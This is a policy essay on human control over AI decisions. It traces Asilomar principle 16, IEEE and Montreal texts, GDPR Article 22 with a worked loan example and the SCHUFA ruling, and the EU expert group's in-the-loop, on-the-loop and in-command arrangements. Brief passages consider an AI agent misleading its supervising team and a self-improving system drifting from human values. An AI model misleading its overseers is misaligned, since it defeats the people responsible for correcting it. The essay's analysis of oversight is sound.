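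One of Prunkl's examples is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that tried to manipulate voters. A voter who falls for such a campaign can still vote for anyone, but may do so for reasons someone else planted. By contrast, a passenger in a driverless car that ignores instructions knows where to go but cannot get there. Rules against manipulation would protect the voter but not the passenger, who needs authority over the car.

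Choosing whether to delegate and having the right to opt out are mainly matters of agency. The draft's warning about personalised services that manipulate people concerns authenticity. Agency and authenticity can interact, because an assistant might gradually steer its user towards delegating more decisions. The user would still choose to delegate each one, but the assistant would have partly created the wish to do so.

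Prunkl recommended the philosopher John Christman's test of whether people would feel alienated from a decision if they reflected on it critically. Applying the test requires asking users, since their behaviour alone does not show whether they would. A customer who clicks "accept" whenever a website proposes an automated decision has used the draft's right to decide, but the clicks are poor evidence that the customer wanted any of those decisions.

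Prunkl's list of threats to agency includes loss of opportunities, loss of basic liberties, paternalism and loss of the competence to make decisions. People may lose that competence when they routinely leave medical or financial decisions to AI. Of these threats to personal autonomy, this one is closest to loss of control, because people who can no longer make a decision are badly placed to take it back from AI.

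Still, either problem can occur without the other. A police state might have perfect control over its surveillance software, which it can correct or stop at any time, while its citizens have very little autonomy. The citizens of a free country might have authentic beliefs and plenty of options while their electric grid depends on software that nobody can safely switch off. Their autonomy would suffer once the grid failed, but checking their personal freedom before then would not reveal the problem.

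### The IEEE and Montreal texts

The drafters did not have to treat delegation as a matter of personal autonomy. IEEE had dealt with it under law and accountability. The *Executive Summary* of the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in December 2017, recommends that governments and industry identify decisions that "should never be delegated" to AI systems, then adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. Such rules would limit everyone's choice, and a consumer could not waive them by clicking a button. The recommendation gives no guidance on decisions outside the forbidden list.

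The IEEE version of December 2016 already set one such limit, stating that AI systems, given their abilities at the time, should under no circumstances make court decisions. It also recommended that individuals be able to appeal to a human, which is a form of human review. It was less strict about human oversight, proposing to require it only where a system's main purpose was to improve human performance or eliminate human error. It treated convenience as the purpose of autonomous cars and argued that oversight would defeat that purpose.

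The general line about decisions that nobody should delegate is missing from the law chapter of that first version, so IEEE seems to have added it after Asilomar. John Havens, who ran the IEEE initiative, discussed principle 16 with Ariel Conn in 2017. Principle 16 may therefore have influenced the line, but the evidence is weaker than for the European ethics group. The wording is less similar, and the line forbids some delegation, whereas principle 16 protects people's choice of whether to delegate.

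IEEE's influence on AI4People is documented. Floridi and colleagues used the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as one of their six lists of principles, and its First Edition names three of them, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, as members of the IEEE initiative's executive committee.

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* followed in 2019 and kept the rule on delegation. It left out the chapters on autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. The earlier IEEE summary had reported theories that the unintended behaviour of such systems would become "increasingly dangerous and difficult to correct". The editors attributed the omission to timing, so it is not evidence that IEEE had stopped worrying about these subjects.

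The wording of the Montréal Declaration moved away from control over machines. The draft of November 2017, as Floridi and colleagues quote it, called on developers to promote the autonomy of human beings and control the autonomy of computer systems. The final version came out on 4 December 2018, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In that version, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the principle of autonomy aims at "increasing people's control over their lives and their surroundings". The principle opposes imposed lifestyles, propaganda and techniques that capture attention, and does not mention delegation.

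The Montreal Declaration's nearest equivalent to Asilomar principle 16 is in its section on responsibility. Where a decision affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, a human being must take the final decision, "where time and circumstance permit". This is stricter than principle 16 for criminal sentencing, because a court may not choose to leave the final decision to a program. It is much looser for emergency braking, where there is no time for a human decision. The exception therefore covers the systems that Roman Yampolskiy considered too fast for people to supervise. It does not extend to killing, which must always be a human decision.

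AI4People worked from the draft of the Montreal Declaration because the final version appeared too late. The demand to restrict the autonomy of machines therefore entered the European discussion partly through a sentence that the Montreal drafters later dropped from their principle of autonomy.

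## The right to have a human review an individual decision

The expert group's phrase about deciding "to be subject to" AI decisions closely resembles an older rule in EU data protection law. Since 1995, that law has given people a right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the group cited in its final guidelines.

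Lawmakers wrote this rule with databases and credit scores in mind, not out of worry about highly capable AI, and it applies even to very simple software. As Bygrave points out in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, many government programs that calculate welfare payments apply fixed legal rules and do not use machine learning. Human review therefore came into AI policy with its own purpose, to protect an individual from a particular decision.

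### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

A French law of January 1978 already barred courts from basing a ruling about someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for a decision.

When the European Commission proposed a Europe-wide rule in the early 1990s, it warned that people may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks so objective, and abdicate their own responsibility. An official who does this has delegated a decision without choosing to, so the Commission's original concern was similar to the one behind principle 16.

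Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive made the rule part of EU law in 1995, and Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced it.

| | Article 15 of the directive (1995) | Article 22 of the GDPR (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Each member state had to write it into national law | Applies directly in every member state since May 2018 |
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on an automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work | Those based solely on any automated processing of personal data, including such evaluations |
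| Effect on the person | Legal or significant | Legal or "similarly" significant |
| Exceptions | Contracts; authorisation by law | Contracts, if the automated decision is necessary; authorisation by law; explicit consent |
| Safeguards | Suitable measures, such as a chance to put one's point of view | For contracts and consent, at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision |

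The safeguards changed most between the directive and the GDPR. Under the directive, a bank could let a customer send in comments, but the wording did not expressly require a person to reconsider the case. The GDPR does require this. Companies also risk larger penalties under the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### A refused loan

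Suppose Anna applies for a loan of €10,000 on a bank's website. A program calculates a score from her data and refuses her within seconds, before any employee has seen the application. Article 22 applies if the case meets three conditions:

1. Someone or something has made a decision about her.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

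The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal arguably has no legal effect, since nobody is entitled to a loan, but its effect on the applicant is significant enough to qualify.

The bank has therefore broken the law unless it can use one of the exceptions. It might say that it needs an automated decision to enter into a contract with Anna. This is plausible for €50 of instant credit at a shop checkout, but much less so for a mortgage, which the bank's staff have time to assess. It might point to a national law that permits automated credit decisions and protects applicants. Or Anna might have given explicit consent, although consent counts under the GDPR only if she gave it freely.

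If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Anna can give her point of view, contest the refusal and ask for a person at the bank to intervene. If the bank relies on a national law, that law must provide the safeguards.

Perhaps the program counted an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Anna explains this, an employee checks, and the bank corrects the record and lends her the money. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law scholar Aziz Huq (2020) retells a similar story about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and so could not get federal housing assistance. The error was found only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

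Review helps Anna less if the debt really is hers. Even a sympathetic employee may confirm the refusal, because Article 22 entitles her to have her case reconsidered but does not guarantee her a loan.

The right also does little to fix the program itself. If the program keeps confusing people who share a name, Anna's challenge corrects one record and does nothing for applicants who never complain. Data protection authorities can go further and ban unlawful processing.

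### What a rubber stamp does to the right

The bank could respond to Article 22 by paying an employee to confirm each refusal with a click. On paper, the decision would then no longer be "solely" automated. Anna would lose the protection of Article 22, including her right to have someone properly examine her case, and could be worse off than if no employee were involved.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls this arrangement "quasi-automation". One of Wagner's examples is software that searches flight bookings and social media for possible criminals and suggests which passengers the police should stop. Legally, a human makes every decision, and officers are free to ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thought it highly unlikely that they would, partly because the police use the searches to adjust the system. The EU's border agency has estimated that guards have an average of 12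 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubted that they would have much longer to assess a computer's result.

National data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their joint guidance on the GDPR. Under that guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

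This test is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply. An employee who overrules the program in one case out of 200 may be approving its decisions without examining them, or the program may have been right in the other 199 cases. An inspector would need to know whether she had the time, information and permission to disagree. Experiments have found that even reviewers who have all three can miss a program's mistakes.

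### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A German bank refused her a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, according to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case*. She then complained about SCHUFA's handling of her data.

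SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duties under Article 22.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The Court announced that such scoring is "prohibited in principle" where banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

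This makes rubber stamps much less useful to companies. If Anna's bank buys its scores from an agency and an employee routinely follows them, the employee's click no longer helps the bank, because the agency's score already counts as a decision made without human involvement. The same reasoning seems to cover a bank that calculates its own scores, but the Court did not rule on that. It also did not set a threshold for when a bank draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly does, but it is less clear whether a bank does if its staff give equal weight to the score and a long interview.

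The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. Anna's bank therefore needs an exception even if Anna has never heard of the GDPR. The Court read the article this way even though its wording, which entitles a person "not to be subject to" certain decisions, suggests a right that people have to claim.

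The Court left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, to decide whether German law provides a valid exception for credit scoring. The ban's exceptions are broad enough to leave a lot of room for automated decisions. Bygrave thinks the GDPR's rules on such decisions have considerable potential but are too narrow and ambiguous to work by themselves.

### Whether the digital omnibus has changed Article 22

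The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The part on data is separate from the part that postponed duties under the AI Act. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes how far the two had diverged by June 2026.

Article 22 now starts from a ban on automated decisions. The Commission's proposal would instead have listed the cases in which companies may use them. It would also have let a bank rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, removing the obvious objection to an automated mortgage refusal. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban.

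Member states seem to have agreed with the critics. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text under discussion in the Council appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council settled its position on 21 October. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes changes to the GDPR on personal data and AI training but does not mention Article 22.

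Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should have its position in February 2027 and that negotiations can start only then. As of December 2026, the omnibus has therefore changed nothing in Article 22, and Anna's rights are the same as in 2018.

### Human review among AI principles in 2020

By the end of the 2010s, human review had spread from data protection law into general statements on AI. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center measured how far in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which compared 36 prominent documents. Of these, 69% contained some principle on human control of technology. The researchers distinguished three kinds, and a document could contain more than one:

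- 64% had a general principle of human control.
- 33% called for human review of automated decisions.
- 8%, or three documents, called for a way to opt out of automated decisions.

The study used Asilomar principle 16 as an example of a general principle of human control. By 2020, such general principles were still about twice as common as principles calling for human review. The figures are a snapshot from before the AI Act, and the study gave a company's list of values the same weight as an agreement between governments.

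The study's summary describes the whole theme of human control as a requirement that important decisions remain subject to human review, although only a third of the documents had such a principle. A reader of the summary could easily mistake principle 16 for a rule about appeals.

### Contesting, opting out and keeping machines out

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, finds that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some right to a human decision. The proposals it covers take three main forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines from particular kinds of decisions. Article 22 contains some of each. It starts from a ban, lets people waive it by consenting,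 and gives them a human reviewer if the decision goes ahead.

Huq looked for a general justification for such rights against the state and found none. He examined whether human decisions are more accurate across a population, whether people have an interest in taking part and giving reasons, whether machines fail to treat people as individuals, and whether machine decisions harm society. He also questioned the contrast between human and machine decisions, because people design the machines. In his view, the dispute is about when humans get involved. The bank's managers were involved in the decision to refuse Anna when they approved the program, and she wants a person to be involved again now that the program has produced a result.

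The right to contest is the easiest to defend. The computer had wrong information about Catherine Taylor. She knew the correct information, but it came to light only because a person took the trouble to check. Review also takes fairly little work, because most people accept the decisions they get.

The right to review also has a weakness, because it helps only the people who appeal. If a faulty program refuses 10,000 applicants and 200 of them appeal, the reviewers' work does nothing for the other 9,800. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about one in ten borrowers defaults among those it gives a 10% risk. Correcting the program helps people who never complain, and this seems the better remedy for systematic errors.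 It would not necessarily help Taylor, since a program can be right about groups and still confuse two people with the same name. There is a good case for both rights, even if neither follows from a general right to a human decision.

**The right to opt out** spares people from having to prove an error. A loan applicant who simply objects to being judged by a computer could ask for a human before any harm is done, even if the program is excellent. But the lender has to keep enough trained staff to offer a real alternative, and the human may be slower, more biased or less accurate. Lenders might also start to treat opting out as a sign that an applicant expects a bad score, which would make the right risky to use, particularly for the people who most want it.

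The right to exclude machines from a class of decisions protects people who would never think to object. The French rule of 1978 did this for courts, and the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* recommended the same. Huq himself accepts some limits of this kind. He argues that machines should not make decisions that call for ethical judgment, or decisions for which there is nothing suitable to predict. For example, if no measurable quantity tracks how well employees do their jobs, employers should not evaluate them by machine.

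A ban excludes even machines that work better than people, and it denies a choice to anyone who would trust the software more than a tired official. It is also not always clear what a ban forbids. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computed risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. A judge may still read the score, and one who always follows it complies in form only. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid decision-makers, part human and part AI, will make this even less clear. The same problem affects the other two rights, because Anna's human reviewer may ask an AI assistant for advice.

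Of these rights, only the right to exclude machines closely resembles the choice of whether to delegate. Whether Anna contests the refusal or opts out, the bank's policy of delegating stays in place. A rule that keeps machines out of sentencing determines in advance whether anyone may delegate that kind of decision, and a legislature can later reconsider the rule.

Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but stopped using it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower hit rate. A right to a well-calibrated decision would have supported keeping the tool. If "humans" in Principle 16 includes the residents, the principle protects their choice to give it up, even though that choice seems to have been a bad one.

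## Human in the loop, on the loop and in command: the EU expert guidelines of 2019

Anna's right to human review helps her only after the bank's program has refused her a loan. In its final guidelines of April 2019, the EU's expert group dealt with the broader problem of how people should supervise a system that makes such decisions all day. It proposed three arrangements, and the Asilomar question of whether to delegate at all comes up in only one of them.

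### The three arrangements

The first two labels were already common in the debate on autonomous weapons. The experts defined all three by what people are able to do:

- Human-in-the-loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during the design of the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- Human-in-command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

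A decision cycle is one pass from input to output, such as scoring one loan application or braking once for a pedestrian. The experts wrote that human intervention in every cycle is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable. A person cannot intervene when a car has to brake within a fraction of a second. Somebody could check every decision a spam filter makes, but this would be undesirable because they would have to read everyone's mail.

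Two of these definitions are weaker than their names suggest. A caseworker who could open every file but never does is still "in the loop", because the definition requires only the ability to intervene. "On the loop" includes monitoring but no power to step in once the system is running. Human Rights Watch had used the same term in its report *Losing Humanity* (2012) for weapons whose operators can override them, so a reader who knew it from the debate about weapons would expect more control.

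The experts placed the power to override under human-in-command, which can also include deciding not to use an AI system in a particular situation and deciding how much discretion staff keep.

A checklist near the end of the guidelines covers how to stop a system. Developers use it to check whether they have a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether this ends the process or hands control to a human. A question on a voluntary checklist is weak protection, but it applies to any AI system, whereas none of the Asilomar principles plainly calls for a way to stop every AI system.

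### A benefits office with 2,000 claims a day

Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 claims a day. A program proposes a decision on each, and a caseworker needs six minutes to review one properly. Reviewing every claim takes 200 staff hours a day, or 25 people working full time. Reviewing a random 5% sample takes 10 hours, a little more than one person's working day.

If the office has only ten caseworkers, they can still review every claim by spending 2.4 minutes on each. The office could then truthfully report that a human approves every decision, but the review would be much closer to a rubber stamp.

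The sample is cheaper, but it protects the office against a broken program much better than it protects any one claimant against a mistake. If the program gets 2% of claims wrong, it makes 40 errors a day. A 5% sample will contain only about two of them, so even if the reviewers catch both, the other 38 claimants will have to appeal. But if a faulty update pushes the error rate to 20%, the sample will contain about 20 errors, and the office will probably notice that same day.

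Under human-in-command, the managers decide whether the office should use the program at all, and neither calculation helps them with that. They might let the program approve claims but not refuse them. If it proposes 300 refusals a day, reviewing those takes 30 hours, which the office can manage. They might also exclude disability claims, where much depends on how a person describes their pain, or reject the program altogether.

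This choice gets harder to reverse over time. If a caseworker needs half an hour to decide a claim without the program, the office needs 1,000 staff hours a day, or 125 people. A manager who takes over ten years later, when most of those people have left, may have full authority to switch the program off but no realistic way to do it. The experts defined command as an ability, so on a strict reading this manager is no longer in command, though an inspector who checks only the manager's formal powers would not notice.

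Human-in-command is the part of the guidelines that keeps the choice of "how and whether to delegate" from principle 16. Its definition covers deciding "when and how" to use a system, which can include deciding not to use it, so it also covers "whether". It improves on principle 16 in one respect, because people continue to choose after the system is in use.

The survival is only partial, though, because the experts offered the three arrangements as examples of how an organisation may achieve oversight. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them the same way. The benefits office can therefore choose sampling and count as "on the loop" without ever discussing whether it should have bought the program.

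Another part of the requirement might force that discussion. Where a system could harm fundamental rights, the experts wanted an assessment before development, including whether the risks could be reduced or justified as necessary in a democratic society. If they could not, the natural conclusion is not to build the system, although the experts did not say so.

After a trial in the second half of 2019, the group turned its checklist into a self-assessment tool, which it presented in July 2020. The tool lists the three arrangements as possible answers to a question about how people oversee the system. Organisations that fill it in have usually already decided to use AI.

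### The committee that asked for human command

The phrase "human-in-command" was used in Europe before the expert group existed. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups, called for a human-in-command approach in a 2017 opinion. Catelijne Muller of the committee's Workers' Group led the drafting as rapporteur.

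The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch text that the responsible section approved on 4 May, never mentions Asilomar, although the conference had taken place only four months earlier. The full committee adopted the opinion on 31 May, according to the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Muller and her colleagues knew of the wider debate, because they cited Stephen Hawking on the danger that general AI could end humanity. Hawking had endorsed the Asilomar principles, but citing him isn't evidence that the opinion borrowed from principle 16.

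The resemblance is clearest in the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. Muller explained there that she meant more than technical control. She wanted people to decide "if, when and how" to use AI in everyday life, and which tasks to hand over to it.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies may have drawn on Muller's formula as well as the Asilomar principle. The group's phrase "whether, when and how" includes the word "when", which appears in Muller's formula but not in the Asilomar principle.

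The evidence linking the committee to the 2019 guidelines is stronger, though still circumstantial. Muller told EU Reporter that the Commission's plan for an expert group fully incorporated the committee's requests, including one for a European ethical code for AI. Muller then joined the group. The December 2018 draft of the oversight requirement contains none of the three labels. A month later, the EESC (2019) repeated in a position paper that the EU should guarantee a human-in-command approach, and by April the phrase was in the guidelines.

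"Human in command" has a somewhat weaker meaning in the guidelines than it had for the EESC, which wanted machines to remain machines and people to keep control over them "at all times". In the guidelines, command may include the ability to override a system, but it does not have to.

The guidelines also changed who is in command. Muller argued that "it is up to us to decide" whether AI should perform certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions, and "us" plainly meant society. The committee also wanted someone to establish which decisions people may leave to AI systems. In the guidelines, the choice concerns the use of a system "in any particular situation", which sounds like a decision for the individual hospital or benefits office.

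The EESC kept to its broader reading of human-in-command in its later opinion on the proposed AI Act, where it recommended that the law reserve certain decisions for humans. Such a rule would apply to every benefits office in Europe, whereas the guidelines let each office choose which decisions to leave to humans.

The EESC wanted workers to help develop the systems they would work with, so that they would keep enough autonomy and control and enjoy their work. On this view, the caseworkers in the benefits office should have a say before the managers buy the program. If the managers consult them only about the speed of review, the caseworkers are in the loop but not in command.

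### From the machine's autonomy to the human's oversight

The draft by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence contained a rather different requirement. The word "autonomy" in its title referred to machines, and a separate requirement dealt with human autonomy. The final version merged the two.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight) | Human agency and oversight |
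| Place in the list | Fourth of ten, in alphabetical order | First of seven |
| Opens with | The system's details, area of use, impact and level of autonomy | Fundamental rights |
| Governance must be stricter when | The machine has more autonomy | People can exercise less oversight |
| Form of human involvement | More or earlier intervention where the impact on society is greater | In the loop, on the loop or in command |
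| GDPR article cited | None | Article 22 |

The new order makes oversight seem mainly a way of protecting individuals. The final version covers people's rights first, then users' ability to make informed choices, along with Article 22's limits on fully automated decisions, and only then the supervision of the machine. The experts added that oversight should prevent "other adverse effects", which is broad enough to include loss of control, but they did not name that risk.

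In the draft, the experts sorted machine autonomy into five levels. At the lowest level, a program reacts to inputs in ways its developer has coded. At the fourth, people set goals and the system chooses its own actions or plans. At the fifth, the system would have to understand the rules and conventions of some part of the world. Other things being equal, the experts required more testing and stricter governance for systems given more autonomy.

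The final guidelines required more testing and stricter governance the less oversight a human can exercise. The two rules often agree, since people usually find it harder to oversee a machine that makes its own plans, but they lead to different results in some important cases.

If the benefits office uses a fixed formula and nobody checks the results, the machine has almost no autonomy. The draft rule would therefore require little, even though the formula could wrongly refuse thousands of people. The final rule would require a lot, and is clearly better here.

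An AI agent that works towards a goal for weeks, supervised by a skilled team, is a harder case. Under the draft rule, the agent faces strict requirements whatever the team does. Under the final rule, the team's presence loosens those requirements, which is reasonable if the team understands what the agent is doing and can stop it. If the agent can mislead the team, people exercise much less oversight than they believe, and the company may relax its testing when it should not. A company can also look better under the final rule by hiring more supervisors, whereas under the draft rule it would have to give the agent less autonomy.

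For loss of control, the draft rule has the advantage that it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how good the supervision is. The final rule also has advantages, because "less oversight" is closer to what people lose when they lose control, and a very autonomous system is not dangerous if people can reliably correct it. The experts could have kept both rules.

Neither rule has an upper limit, so a company may use a system that nobody can oversee if it tests and governs the system strictly enough. Floridi and colleagues, who wanted people to be able to take back any delegated decision, could not have accepted such a system.

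The final version dropped two smaller passages from the draft. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence required that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", meaning when there is less information on whether they are doing well. This matters for long tasks, where an error may not show for weeks. The final requirement on oversight has no equivalent. A footnote in the draft also listed the Asilomar principles among the sources of AI4People, but the corresponding footnote in the final version does not name them.

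### The dispute over long-term concerns

The draft's most explicit warning about loss of control came at the end of its first chapter, under "Potential longer-term concerns", rather than in the requirement on oversight. There the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed three possible developments: AI that has subjective experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision.

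In a footnote, the experts explained the danger of the last one. A general AI might develop a successor, perhaps a more powerful one, which might then develop another. Such a system might lose alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that the original goals survived every step. Asilomar principle 22 addresses the same subject. The experts asked that research in this area follow safety conditions and an ethics of risk, but did not specify the conditions.

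They called such concerns speculative, wrote that these systems "still seem to belong to the very distant future", and excluded systems that merely learn from experience. They argued that the concerns still deserved attention because even a very low probability can matter if the harm is very great, and they wanted to invest resources in reducing the uncertainty about long-term risks.

Even so, the members could not agree on the long-term concerns. A notice above the passage described it as "highly controversial" and invited public comment. The members also disagreed, though less sharply, about the rest of the draft's list of critical concerns, which covered face recognition, AI that people mistake for a human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons.

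The final version shortened the passage and moved it to the end, after the checklist, in a part with examples of opportunities and concerns. The experts still held that a risk-based approach should take account of rare, high-impact events, and they called for regular assessments of the subject. In a footnote, they listed general AI, artificial consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI as examples that some people give, and said that many others consider these unrealistic. They left out recursive self-improvement and the explanation of how a system might lose its alignment with human values.

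The call for regular assessments is a little more definite than the draft's invitation to keep the risks in mind. But it refers only to a list of names, without the draft's explanation of what could go wrong. An official turning the final guidelines into law would have found a detailed requirement on oversight, but only an unexplained, contested footnote on these risks.

None of the published versions gives a reason for the cut. The members' disagreement alone might explain it, since a contested passage is an obvious one to shorten.

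Two members criticised the process in public. One of them, Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, wrote with her colleague Daniel Leufer that the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, they argued that this gave industry too much influence, and urged the Commission to define red lines for uses of AI that Europe should not allow. They supported the guidelines' values but wanted enforceable law. Their account does not discuss long-term concerns.

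Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, criticised the guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He wrote that they ignored long-term risks and that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", though he still considered the guidelines the best in the world. "Ignored" is slightly too strong, since a paragraph on long-term risks remained, but none of the seven requirements builds on it. His account supports the claim that industry weakened the prohibitions. It is weaker evidence that industry was responsible for the treatment of long-term risks, because members without any commercial interest could also have thought general AI too remote to include.

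The EESC, the committee behind human-in-command, had faced the same tension two years earlier and handled it differently. It complained that the discussion of superintelligence, though important, was overshadowing the debate about existing uses of AI, yet it kept superintelligence as one of its eleven areas of concern. It mentioned experts who favour a "kill switch" for a runaway system, then set out its own human-in-command approach in the next paragraph. It also asked policy-makers to watch for striking jumps in AI's abilities that might signal general AI.

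In 2017, human-in-command was thus partly a response to the fear of machines that nobody can stop. In the expert guidelines of April 2019, the phrase appeared in a requirement about users' rights and the supervision of ordinary systems, while that fear was discussed at the other end of the document. This change did not require anyone to reject the original idea, because the term also makes sense without it.

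### Koulu's critique

Riikka Koulu, a law scholar at the University of Helsinki, examined three EU policy documents on AI in *Human Control over Automation* (2020) and argued that their focus on human control was "insufficient and misguided".

Koulu argues that policy-makers recommended human oversight without taking into account research on how people work with computers, which had long shown the shortcomings of human control over automation. The policy-makers' documents are not binding, but they shape how lawmakers understand a problem, and once human oversight becomes a legal procedure, it is much harder to question whether it works. People subject to automated legal decisions could then have a safeguard that does not protect them. Koulu considers this far more serious for a decision on refugee status than for a list of search results.

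Koulu also objected to the contrast between human and machine on which the policy is based. In the benefits office, people wrote the eligibility rules, chose the data and decided how many errors were acceptable. If the office adds a caseworker at the end and calls this human control, it draws attention away from the people who made those choices.

Koulu interpreted the emphasis on oversight as a sign of a broader fear of losing control, presented as an ethical concern about digital technology. This fear covers both the danger that people can no longer correct or stop a system and the worry that legal decisions lose their legitimacy when no human makes them. If Koulu is right, EU policy-makers were still concerned about control in 2019, but the remedy they chose, human oversight, was better suited to benefits claims than to self-improving AI.

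The guidelines answer part of this objection. The experts were evidently aware that people make imperfect supervisors. They conceded that intervention in every decision is often impossible or undesirable, and their checklist includes a question about whether an organisation has guarded against staff relying too much on a system. But the concession is about whether a person can step in, while Koulu objects that stepping in may achieve little. Nor does a single question about over-reliance settle how well the caseworkers in the benefits office would perform.

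Others defend human participation for its own sake. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Koulu discusses, holds that legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them. On this view, claimants are entitled to a procedure with people in it even if those people catch few errors. This is a serious argument for real participation, but a caseworker who has 2.4 minutes per claim hardly provides that.

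Koulu's critique also applies less to human-in-command than to the other two arrangements, at least when people use it to decide what not to delegate. People in or on the loop have to notice when a machine is wrong, and Koulu doubts that they can. A government that keeps machines out of asylum decisions has no machine errors to catch in them. Koulu's warning that voluntary guidelines could become law still proved right, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight.

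## From "human determination" to "human agency and oversight" in the OECD principles

Six weeks after the EU's experts presented their guidelines, OECD governments adopted a much shorter text in which human control is only an example of a safeguard. Principle 1.2 of the 2019 Recommendation asks "AI actors", including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI, to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. To this end, they should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and are in keeping with the state of the art.

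That wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. "Such as" lets them choose a different safeguard, and "capacity for" requires only that a person be able to determine something, whether or not anyone ever does. The reference to the state of the art presumably means that safeguards should improve as techniques do, but it could also excuse weak supervision of the most advanced systems. If nobody yet knows how to supervise an AI agent that works alone for weeks, a company could argue that very little supervision is consistent with the state of the art.

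### What "human determination" could mean

The Recommendation does not define the phrase. Suppose an examination board uses a program to mark essays. "Capacity for human determination" could mean at least three things:

- An examiner can step in and change any mark before the board issues it.
- A student who disputes a mark can have a person set the final one.
- The board, or the public through its representatives, determines which exams a program may mark at all.

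Only the last reading resembles the Asilomar choice of whether to delegate. The OECD's explanation of the original principle supports the first reading, because it equates human determination with a "human in the loop", which it mentions alongside impact assessments, codes of conduct and quality labels. It also calls for a capacity for "human intervention and oversight", so the OECD was using "oversight" to explain the principle before it changed the text.

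Good evidence also supports the second reading. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a declaration by civil society groups and experts, includes a "Right to Human Determination", which gives everyone the right to a final determination made by a person. The explanatory memorandum concedes that nobody can insert a human decision before an autonomous vehicle acts. In such cases, the right amounts to a form of human review, in which a person must assess the outcome if the system fails.

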